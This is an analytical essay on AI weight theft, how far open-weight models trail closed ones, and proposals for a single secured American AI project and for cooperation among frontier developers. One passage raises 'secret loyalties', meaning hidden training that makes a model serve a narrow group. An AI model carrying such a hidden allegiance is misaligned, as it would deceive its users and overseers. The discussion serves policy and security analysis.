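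Companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute have stayed close to them, which is odd if compute matters so much. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls it surprising that the best closed models have not pulled further ahead, and credits open-weight developers with plenty of talent and enough compute to keep up on established benchmarks. It also considers closed models more reliable in ways that benchmarks miss. Compute seems to determine who can lead, but a good team can follow with much less. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to start running short of money as early as late 2026, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. If that happens, there may be fewer close followers even if security doesn't improve.

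Automated research would make compute even more important, because a developer could use chips to do the work that xAI had to hire people for. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that AI's help with research was noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. If a follower is six months behind when automation doubles only the leader's speed, then over the next year the leader does two years' work at the old pace while the follower does one, which leaves the follower 18 months behind. A newly hired researcher's knowledge of the leader's methods would also go out of date much sooner.

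Theft would matter far more in that case, but only if the thief had enough chips. In the scenario of countries X and Y, enough was about a quarter of the leader's compute, and Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's compute. But a government could pool its country's chips. Cottier and Bye cite sales of 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, or 62% of Colossus 2. American developers have other large sites, so China's compute would be less than 62% of the leader's, but a Chinese government that stole an automated researcher and took over the country's chips might well have enough to compete.

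A developer might not need to steal a model to get AI help with its research. Late in the development of Moonshot AI's K3, an early version of the model did most of the company's work on kernels, the low-level programs that make chips run efficiently. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 was about as good at this as Claude Fable 5. Kernel work is only a small part of AI research, but anyone with enough chips can now download K3 and use it for that work.

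## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Anyone with enough chips can download and run Kimi K3, so stealing a closed model that is no better would be a waste of effort. Open-weight developers may soon match today's best closed models. The time they take to catch up therefore limits how much a thief gains by stealing weights and how much security can protect.

### What a thief gains

Suppose an open-weight model matches a closed one *L* months after the closed model's release. A thief who copies the closed model on release day has it *L* months before an equal one is free to download. If the theft comes *k* months after release, the thief gains only *L* − *k* months. A developer may also finish a model *h* months before releasing it, and a thief who takes it as soon as it is finished gains

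*h* + *L* months.

If open-weight models trail closed ones by four months, a thief who steals a closed model on release day gets its capabilities four months before an open-weight model matches them. Stealing it three months later gains only one month, while stealing it three months before release gains seven. Weights are therefore most worth protecting before release. Once an open-weight model has caught up, the old weights are of little use to a thief, except for what they reveal about the model's design.

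The limit applies to each theft separately. A state that stole every new model would stay level with the leader, and so ahead of anyone who waited for open releases. The benefit of security therefore depends on what makes a model dangerous. If the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, security keeps that ability from thieves for *L* months, after which anyone can download it. If the danger comes from having rivals close behind, security can preserve a lead of several months for as long as it keeps thieves out.

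All this assumes that the open-weight model is as good as the closed one. A model can match another on benchmarks and still be worse at the work a thief wants it for. Epoch AI tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

Developers might also stop publishing weights. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an interface, although Alibaba publishes the weights of many other models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. If all open releases stopped, the lag would grow by a month every month, and stolen weights would keep their value much longer.

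### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the gap is to count the time between the first closed model passing a certain score on a benchmark and the first open-weight model doing so. In 2026 a group of researchers did this for 17 benchmarks, with thresholds usually five percentage points apart, and got about 110 measurements. Many benchmarks lacked results for some important models, so the group left out any measurement that a missing model would probably have changed a lot.

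OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to pass several of these thresholds. DeepSeek R1 was the first open-weight model to pass them, on 20 January 2025. That is a gap of 130 days, or

130 / 30.4 ≈ 4.3 months.

This figure measures both a backward-looking gap and a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap is how far the best open-weight model trailed in January 2025, when it was about as good as the best closed model of 4.3 months earlier. The forward-looking gap is how long the best closed model of September 2024 went without an open-weight equal, which was also 4.3 months because both gaps describe the same pair of models. Researchers can already measure today's backward-looking gap, but they can't measure today's forward-looking gap until an open-weight model matches today's best closed model.

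A developer deciding how well to guard a new model needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match it. The published figures measure how long they took to match earlier closed models, so they will be too low if open-weight developers are falling further behind and too high if they are catching up.

Epoch AI's method starts by combining many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models have often taken different tests, so the calculation estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark at the same time. In the standard form of this kind of calculation, a model of ability *C* should score

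1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should get 50%. On the scale that Epoch AI uses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Drawing one line for the best closed score over time and another for the best open-weight score gives the lag as the horizontal distance between them.

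### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for seven weeks in the summer of 2024.

By May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four months. This time it took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the last day when the best closed model was not clearly better. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

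The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months on hacking alone, down from six to ten in most of 2025. It published the estimate in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, based on tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In attacks on simulated networks, including one that requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

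In October 2026, Epoch AI's own figure put open-weight models 6-7 months behind closed ones on hacking (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The figure comes from a version of the ECI that combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, also from Epoch AI, says most of these test whether a model can write working exploits. Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

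Claude Mythos Preview scored 165 on the index in April, and six months later no open-weight model on the index had matched it. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Uren's claim in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026), that open-weight models had already closed the gap was premature.

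The most recent estimate, from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), is for 3 December 2026 and uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Without Chinese open-weight models, the lag that day would have been about six months instead of three.

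Dborin predicted in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* that open models would reach the frontier on that date. The forecast missed by 31 points, which is a good reason not to extrapolate a trend in the lag very far.

### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Ability compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General, average since January 2023 | 3 |
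| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January 2026 | 4 |
| Study of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | General, public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| Study of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | General, private benchmarks | 8–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General, best open-weight model that day | 3 |

Private benchmarks, whose owners keep the questions secret, give the longest lags. Developers may train on the questions in public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI also notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising their public scores.

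Some of the difference, however, may come from the testing. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose copies can perform slightly worse than the originals. OpenAI had some access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which may have helped its models pass thresholds on it early. Both effects would make the lag on private benchmarks look too long, so the true lag is probably between the public and private figures.

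Researchers also disagree about what counts as catching up. In its May estimate, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open-weight model to have the higher score would have raised the estimated lag from four months to six.

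Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released the previous November. K2.6's uncertainty range ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so the lenient rule could treat it as equal to Gemini 3 Pro or a later model. Such a rule avoids making too much of small differences, but it can only shrink the measured gap between open-weight and closed models.

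The day of measurement matters as well. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, simply because 29 days had passed. Suppose that each new open-weight leader is *r* months behind on release and the next one arrives *T* months later. The lag then rises from *r* to *r* + *T* before it drops again, and averages

*r* + *T*/2.

If *r* is three months and *T* is two months, the average lag is four months. Release-day figures therefore show a smaller gap between open-weight and closed models than averages over time do.

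The choice of benchmarks can change how far behind a given model appears. Using the benchmarks of each period, Cloutier and colleagues found that open-weight models did not catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024, more than a year after GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Raschka puts the same Llama model only 71 days behind the closed frontier at its release, and on Epoch AI's index it was level with the best models.

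Estimates of the lag differ for other skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* puts the lag higher, saying that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

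Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and by as much as 14. This is different from the gap between open and closed models, since it leaves out American open-weight models such as Llama 3.1, which for a time were the best that anyone could download. Those models matter here because a potential thief could use a free model from any country.

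Evidence is mixed on whether the lag is growing. In the study of 17 benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that the lag had shrunk for hacking. In Raschka's figures, R1 was 130 days behind when it was released, K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. Interconnects predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage from training directly on their users' feedback. Developers get less of this feedback when people run the models on their own machines.

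Three months is probably too low an estimate of the gap for a thief who wants a model for real work, because it relies on a single index and a very recent open release. About six months is a reasonable working figure for models already on sale.

### Models that developers have not released

All of these figures measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but its developer may have had it for much longer. Acharya and Delaney note in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it already had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition, and did not plan to release it for months. They call such internal models America's greatest technological advantage and a serious vulnerability, since dangerous skills in hacking and designing biological weapons appear in them first.

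Nobody outside the companies knows how long they usually wait to release a finished model. One person on an online forum normally assumes that internal models are about six months ahead of released ones, but isn't sure the estimate is good. If it is right, a thief who took a model as soon as it was finished would gain about a year over waiting for a comparable open-weight model, because open-weight models trail released closed models by about another six months.

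The delay before public release varies a lot between models. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to the public 13 days later, according to Mantell and Stewart. But a developer that withholds a model because it is dangerous may never release it. The gain from stealing such a model lasts until an open-weight developer builds an equal one, which may take longer if that developer can't study or distil the original.

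Open-weight developers have unreleased models too, so Moonshot, like Anthropic, may be ahead of what it has published. This affects comparisons of the two companies, but it doesn't reduce what a thief gains by stealing a closed model, because nobody can download Moonshot's internal models either.

The most valuable model to steal is therefore one that few outsiders know exists. The secrecy may protect it a little, but it also keeps rivals and the public from learning how far the developer has got.

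### What a few months are worth

A lag of six months makes weight security a poor way to limit a particular ability to a few organisations for years. If a government wanted to restrict a dangerous ability for five years, perfect security would keep it from thieves for only the first six months, a tenth of that time. After that, anyone with enough chips could download and run an open-weight model that had it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, without a data centre, match the frontier within a year.

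Open-weight models that are months behind closed ones can already do harm, so a criminal with a modest target has little reason to steal a closed model. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had written working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Open-weight models can also be very cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

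AISI describes the lag as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers can download something similar. Theft would remove that delay for anyone who had the stolen copy. Six months of protection could do lasting good if defenders use it to prepare, because a flaw they fix stays fixed on every computer that gets the update. The same delay would do less to prevent biological attacks, because nobody has a comparable way to protect people against a new disease in six months.

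The value of a month also depends on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla found that the length of task closed models can handle doubles about every 5.5 months. With its lag of 4.4 months, closed models can therefore handle tasks

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open-weight ones can. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month and the lag stayed the same, the ratio would be 2^4.4, or about 21. A thief with enough compute to continue the research would then gain far more from a few months than today's figures suggest.

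Developers might stop releasing open weights once their models can automate AI research. They would have strong commercial reasons to keep such models to themselves, and their governments might forbid them to publish the weights. Theft might then be the only way for an outsider to get such a model without building one. So the lag is a good reason to expect little from weight security today, but it may stop limiting what a thief gains just when a stolen model would be most useful for building the next one.

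## The proposal for a single, secured Western project

A stolen model would help a rival most once AI can do AI research. Some people doubt that any company could protect such a model from a determined state, and want the leading Western developers to merge into one project protected by the government. Nearly all of those developers are American, so in practice the project would be American, perhaps with allies.

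### What the advocates propose

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would have some kind of project to build human-level AI. He expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred of their researchers to move to a secure site, while Congress provided trillions of dollars for chips and power. The companies could stay privately owned and work with the Defense Department as Boeing does.

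Aschenbrenner said he was mainly forecasting such a project, but he also thought it the only sane option. He argued that a private company probably couldn't protect its model weights from a state whose spies had made stealing them their top priority. The government, he thought, could vet and monitor staff much more strictly, and defend the data centres against physical attack. With no American rivals, the project could use part of its lead to work on safety without first persuading competitors to slow down too. Elected officials, instead of chief executives, would control a superintelligence.

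A single project might also simplify talks with China, which would no longer have to wonder whether every American company would keep to a deal. But the government could get much the same advantage from a law that bound all the developers.

Other calls for a project have been vaguer. Gibbons (2026) recounts in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that a commission advising Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024, and that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. Senator Mark Warner, when he chaired the intelligence committee, publicly wondered whether the country should merge OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The commission wanted a programme to win the race, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted a lead long enough to use some of it for safety. A merged project could serve either aim, and outsiders might not know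 which one it served until late.

A government project also doesn't have to be a merger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalising the existing developers, starting a separate government project, and forming a partnership with companies. A separate project that didn't absorb the others would add a developer to the race.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, ranks a partnership between the United States, its allies and the main companies above both private companies and a purely national project. The partnership would follow the model of the programme that built the F-35 fighter.

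| Property | Private companies | National project | Allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure from theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for its owners to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are one researcher's judgements, but they show what a national project would give up for its security. The national project ranks first only for protection from theft and last for three other properties. If every row counts equally, which is arbitrary, the allied project does best with 10 points, and the national project and the private companies tie at 16 (fewer points are better).

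Belfield also warns against leaving allies out. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control essential steps in making advanced chips, and excluded allies might start a project of their own. He doubts they could easily do so, but Britain built its own atomic bomb after the McMahon Act shut it out.

### Fewer rivals at home, the same rival abroad

In 2024 two researchers published an online essay that examined the proposal in more detail than most of its supporters had. They considered how a merger would affect racing, the concentration of power and information security. They opposed it, mainly because of the power it would give one organisation, but said they were very uncertain.

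A merger would end most of the racing among Western developers, although teams inside the project might still compete. The researchers expected this gain to be smaller than it looks, because regulation could also restrain separate companies. Competition also has benefits, since it leads companies to look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and make safer products if customers can tell which products are safer.

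The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling the West's compute would speed up Western AI development, and a longer lead would leave more time for safety. But China might pool its own chips in response, or try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the merger as necessary to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, even with a long lead.

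Gan's race model gives a rough idea of how much difference China makes. If three American developers racing one Chinese developer merged, the field would shrink from four to two. In Gan's main version, this would reduce what each developer demands for a month's delay from 10.6% to 5.0%. Without China, the field would shrink from three to one and the figure would fall from 8.3% to 0.25%, because a lone developer has nobody to beat. In Gan's other version, where each additional developer adds danger, the merger would barely change how hard each developer races but would still remove two sources of danger. Both versions assume evenly matched developers, whereas a merged American project would start well ahead of China.

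A merged project might not stay ahead. One commenter on the essay thought a merger would greatly slow AI progress, as had happened with nuclear fusion. The commenter said that supporters of one type of reactor had won most of the government funding for about half a century. Another commenter replied that the field probably centralised because fusion was hard, not the other way round.

The researchers had counted bureaucracy as a cost because it would shorten the lead over China. People who want more time for safety research would count the same delay as a benefit. Which of them is right depends on the size of the lead. If the project worked 20% more slowly than its rival, a lead of six months would last

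6 / 0.2 = 30 months.

That might be long enough to do a lot of safety work, if the project used the time for it and nobody stole its models.

China might not copy the merger. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* points out that Beijing can already direct its companies through procurement, data rules and compute allocation. Beijing could lose its best researchers if it took over a leading developer, so the article predicts that it will steer companies without seizing them. But even without a merger, the Chinese government could pool chips or order more spying.

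### Would one project be harder to rob?

The security argument for merging is that a single project would have fewer systems to protect, more money than any one company, and closer help from intelligence agencies. The two researchers accepted this but doubted that a merger would make theft less likely. The project would hold the most valuable models in the West, so China would try harder to steal them, and might start earlier, before the defences were ready. The researchers thought the merger would do more to keep models from weaker states and criminals than from China, which has the skill to get past strong defences.

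A simple calculation suggests that this objection needs a large effect to succeed. Suppose each of three companies has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one company loses them is

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

A single project would be safer than three separate companies as long as its own chance of theft stayed below 49%, which is more than twice the chance for each company. But this calculation assumes that every theft is equally bad. A spy who robbed the merged project would get the best model in the West, rather than the third-best model held by the weakest of the three companies.

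Commenters on the essay argued about the attack surface, meaning everything an intruder could try to exploit, including software, buildings and people. One thought merging should shrink it because, for the same total staff and equipment, a merged project would have to check one set of software libraries instead of three.

One of the researchers replied that the total number of employees would not stay the same. In a hypothetical example, the government merges three companies of 100 employees each to beat China, invests heavily, and ends up with 1,000 employees. Another commenter considered the security of the worst-protected project more important, because a thief can target that one if several projects hold similar models.

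The example of 300 and 1,000 employees is easy to turn into risks. If each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26% with 300 people, and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63% with 1,000.

The larger project could return to 26% if vetting reduced each person's chance to about 0.03%, or if only 300 of its 1,000 employees had access to the weights. So the commenter is right about a merger that keeps access narrow, and the researcher is right about one that expands access along with the staff. Aschenbrenner's core team of a few hundred would fit the commenter's case. The Manhattan Project shows how hard it is to keep access narrow, since its spies at Los Alamos worked inside a guarded laboratory.

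The same commenter doubted that earlier attacks would matter much, because the stolen models would be weaker. The researcher agreed that this would reduce the harm, but wasn't confident that good security would be in place by the time the models became dangerous. This is a serious problem for a merger, which would move researchers and computers in a disorderly way just after China had learned how much the United States valued them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that a central project without enough caution and security may damage national security more than leaving things as they are.

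### Who could restrain the project

Aschenbrenner responds to fears about concentrated power by arguing that private companies would concentrate it too. He thinks a chief executive with a superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He argues that the American armed forces could already seize power, but that law, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent it. He adds that the country does not rely on companies with their own nuclear weapons to keep the government's in check.

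The nuclear chain of command is a poor model for shared control. Gibbons notes that the American president alone can order a nuclear launch, that members of Congress have tried to limit this power, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with it. Government ownership would replace several powerful executives with officials who answer to one president. One critic of the merger thought it might work in principle but opposed it for the near future, because the president might choose a leader who didn't take the dangers seriously.

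Competitors are the first check a merger would remove. They have the expertise to spot misconduct in another developer and a reason to expose it. The two researchers worried particularly about secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a model serve a few people's interests. Congress could require outside evaluators to inspect the project's models, but the evaluators would still depend on the project for access and would have no comparable model of their own to check the project's claims against.

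Customers lose bargaining power if they have no other supplier. A company that keeps its best model to itself loses sales to rivals, while a single project would lose little by keeping its best model for the government. The researchers suggested limiting the project to initial training and safety tests, and making it share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would restore some competition, but the project could stop sharing whenever the politicians in charge of it changed their minds. If it gave the companies model weights, thieves would also have more places to steal them from.

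A private company that supplies AI to the government can refuse its requests. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which led to a public dispute. If the government commanded a single merged project, no outside supplier could refuse. Competition also makes a refusal less effective, because the department can turn to a more willing company, but voters can at least learn from a public refusal what officials asked for.

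Employees can restrain a developer by leaving, and sometimes by starting a rival. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, recall that the founders of both companies distrusted the existing developers. They add that both later gave in to the same commercial pressures, so starting a rival may do more to increase the number of developers than to improve safety. Aschenbrenner accepts that staff on a government project would have "reduced freedom to leave". Laws can protect employees who report misconduct to Congress, but someone who resigned over safety would have no other Western frontier developer to join.

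Courts would be a weaker check on the project than they are on private companies. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over harm to children. But the federal government generally can't be sued without its consent, and it can ask a judge to exclude secret evidence. Congress could waive this immunity and let judges with security clearances see the evidence. Courts are probably the easiest check to restore, if Congress acts before the project becomes powerful.

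Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials, and notes that most of Congress didn't know about the Manhattan Project. Belfield describes a safeguard that would let chips start a large training run only after several parties approved it with cryptographic keys. He proposes it to make smuggled chips useless. If allied governments held some of the keys, it could also stop an American president from training a new model alone. The safeguard would require new hardware in the chips, and a project with enough engineers might eventually find a way around it.

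The two researchers asked what would make a project obey such rules once it had enormous power. No supporter of a merger has given a good answer. A government can create inspectors and judges by law, but it can't easily recreate a second organisation able to build the same thing. This seems to be the best reason to keep more than one project.

### Several developers under one standard

The government could keep the companies separate and make them all meet the same security standard. Intelligence agencies could help each company, as they would help a merged project. No company would then fall behind because it was the only one paying for strong security.

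If three companies each have a 20% chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 49%. If the standard lowered each company's chance to about 7%, the chance of at least one theft would fall to 20%, the same as for a single project at 20%. Whether the standard could lower the risk that far depends on enforcement. The two researchers thought the government could protect several projects well enough, but admitted that a demanding standard might be hard to audit. Belfield would give companies a reason to comply by allowing only those that met the standard to buy large numbers of advanced chips.

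A standard might still reduce the number of developers by costing too much. Belfield expects complying with frontier regulation to cost a small fraction of what development does, while Ladish guessed that level 5 alone might take a third of a developer's budget. Both are estimates. The effect on newcomers also depends on whether the cost is fixed or grows with a developer's budget. If a secure site and its staff cost a fixed $2 billion a year (an invented figure), that would be 4% of the budget of a company spending $50 billion, but 40% for one spending $5 billion. If security instead took a third of every budget, large and small developers would slow down equally, and fewer would drop out.

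The cost of guards and isolated networks is partly fixed, while the cost of protective hardware grows with the number of chips. A single data centre on the scale of Colossus 2 already costs about $36 billion, so the cost of compute would exclude most newcomers before the cost of security did. A company able to compete at the frontier could probably afford the fixed part of security.

Regulators could spare small developers by applying the standard only above a training-compute threshold. Belfield discusses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would rise over time. That is about thirty times what DeepSeek used to train V3, so the threshold would have exempted a model that nearly matched GPT-4o. A higher threshold makes it easier for newcomers to compete with the incumbents but leaves more capable models unprotected.

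A rule requiring developers to protect their weights would also stop them from publishing the weights of any model it covered. That would reduce the number of organisations holding American models more than the cost of guards and hardware would. The rule would not apply to Chinese open-weight developers.

### What Washington has done since 2025

The American government had not merged the country's AI developers by early December 2026. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a mid-2026 check on Aschenbrenner's forecasts, found that national security agencies were becoming more involved but that there was no project yet, though his deadline had not passed. He had expected the discovery of Chinese spies at the leading companies to help bring the project about. In October the FBI arrested an alleged spy at OpenAI, according to Hashim and Irwin, but the suspect was a Saudi national and no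 merger followed.

The US government has taken more control over AI companies, which remain separate. *Soft nationalization*, an earlier essay, predicted this, and The Cairo Review uses the same term. During the dispute with Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law. An executive order in June asked developers to give the government early access to new models. The Cairo Review expects the companies to become something like defence contractors. It expects an outright takeover only after a crisis, because of the legal problems and the companies' ties to the rest of the economy. It also mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence.

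Public ownership has had more support than a merger. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that President Trump said on 5 June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill that would make the largest AI companies give half their stock to a public fund, which would have voting rights and seats on their boards. Nathan Sanders, Schneier's co-author, also wants public ownership of OpenAI and Anthropic, but more for the public interest than for security.

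A shareholder with equal stakes in every company doesn't mind which one wins. Large public holdings could therefore make winning matter less and weaken the race without a merger, if the public fund used its votes for that purpose. Managers with shares in their own company would still want to come first. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, objected that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of companies and government. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes central management as well as public ownership.

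The steps taken in the autumn also assumed there would be several developers. Six companies signed the White House Accord in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Trump's Super Intelligence Force, announced in October, is a team of four people that coordinates federal work on AI (Gulf News, *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*, 2026). It has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

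*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, which goes furthest, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. These powers would directly restrain a race among American developers, which is much of what a merger is supposed to achieve, while leaving the companies in competition. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it would not bind China.

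## Agreements among the leading developers

Until Congress passes a law, any limit on how fast American companies develop AI has to come from the companies themselves. Only a few of them are near the frontier, which should make an agreement easier. Economists have a standard result that quantifies this advantage.

### How the number of firms affects cooperation

Suppose *n* equal firms compete for a prize worth *V* in every round. If they cooperate, each gets *V*/*n*. A firm that breaks the agreement takes the whole prize for one round, after which the others stop cooperating and nobody earns anything. The firm's choice depends on its discount factor, δ, which is what a dollar in the next round is worth to it today. Cooperating forever is worth

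(*V*/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = *V*/(*n*(1 − δ)),

which is at least *V* if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms need a discount factor of at least 0.5 to sustain cooperation. The threshold rises to 0.67 for three firms, 0.83 for six and 0.9 for ten, because each extra firm makes everyone's share smaller while the reward for cheating stays the same. Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not certain, because a firm that expects everyone else to race will race too.

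Ordinary impatience would hardly ever prevent cooperation. At the discount rate in Gan's race model, 0.25% a month, δ is 0.9975, which is high enough for about 400 equal firms. Hidden cheating is a more serious obstacle. If a firm can cheat for *k* months before its rivals notice, it takes the whole prize *k* times, and the condition becomes

δ^*k* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The race may also end, for example because someone builds a superintelligence, and then nobody can punish a firm that cheats. If the chance of the race ending is *q* each month, δ falls to 0.9975 × (1 − *q*). The table gives the largest number of equal firms that could keep cooperating, using invented values of *q*.

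| Months before rivals notice cheating | 1% chance a month that the race ends | 5% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 7 | 2 | None |

Cutting the number of firms from ten to three makes cooperation possible in only some of these cases. Ten firms can cooperate as well as three when the race is unlikely to end soon and firms notice cheating quickly. If the race may end soon and cheating stays hidden for a year, even two firms can't cooperate. At a 5% chance of the race ending, noticing cheating after one month instead of six raises the maximum number of firms that can cooperate from three to 19. Secrecy about a developer's progress could easily cancel the benefit of having fewer developers.

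An agreement is even harder to sustain when everyone knows which round will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so every firm cheats then. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. If breaking the agreement could win the race for good, a firm's patience is irrelevant. The firm only has to compare its chance of winning that way with its share of the prize under the agreement.

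Firms in unequal positions also find it harder to cooperate. A firm that gets a share *s* of the prize needs a discount factor of at least 1 − *s*. If three firms split the prize 60, 30 and 10, the smallest needs 0.9, the same as each of ten equal firms would need. This assumes that the smallest firm could take the whole prize by cheating. If it could take only 30%, it would need 0.67. Small followers therefore threaten an agreement only if they have a real chance of overtaking the leaders.

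### The Frontier Model Forum

The leading American developers cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they made a voluntary agreement to share information, although Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. In 2026 they began sharing intelligence on distillation.

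Sharing this intelligence is much easier than agreeing to slow down. A company can warn its rivals about a network of fake accounts without delaying its own research. It also needs their warnings, because distillers turn to whichever developer protects its models least. The main temptation is to collect warnings without giving any, but a company would save very little by doing so.

xAI was not on Felstead's list, although the American agencies' advisory of September 2026 named its Grok models among the targets. A distiller shut out by the members might still have been able to use Grok. Even so, the arrangement is a fair example of a small group cooperating to protect its models. If it works, it keeps followers further behind, which helps the members whether or not they spend the time on safety.

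### From a petition to the White House Accord

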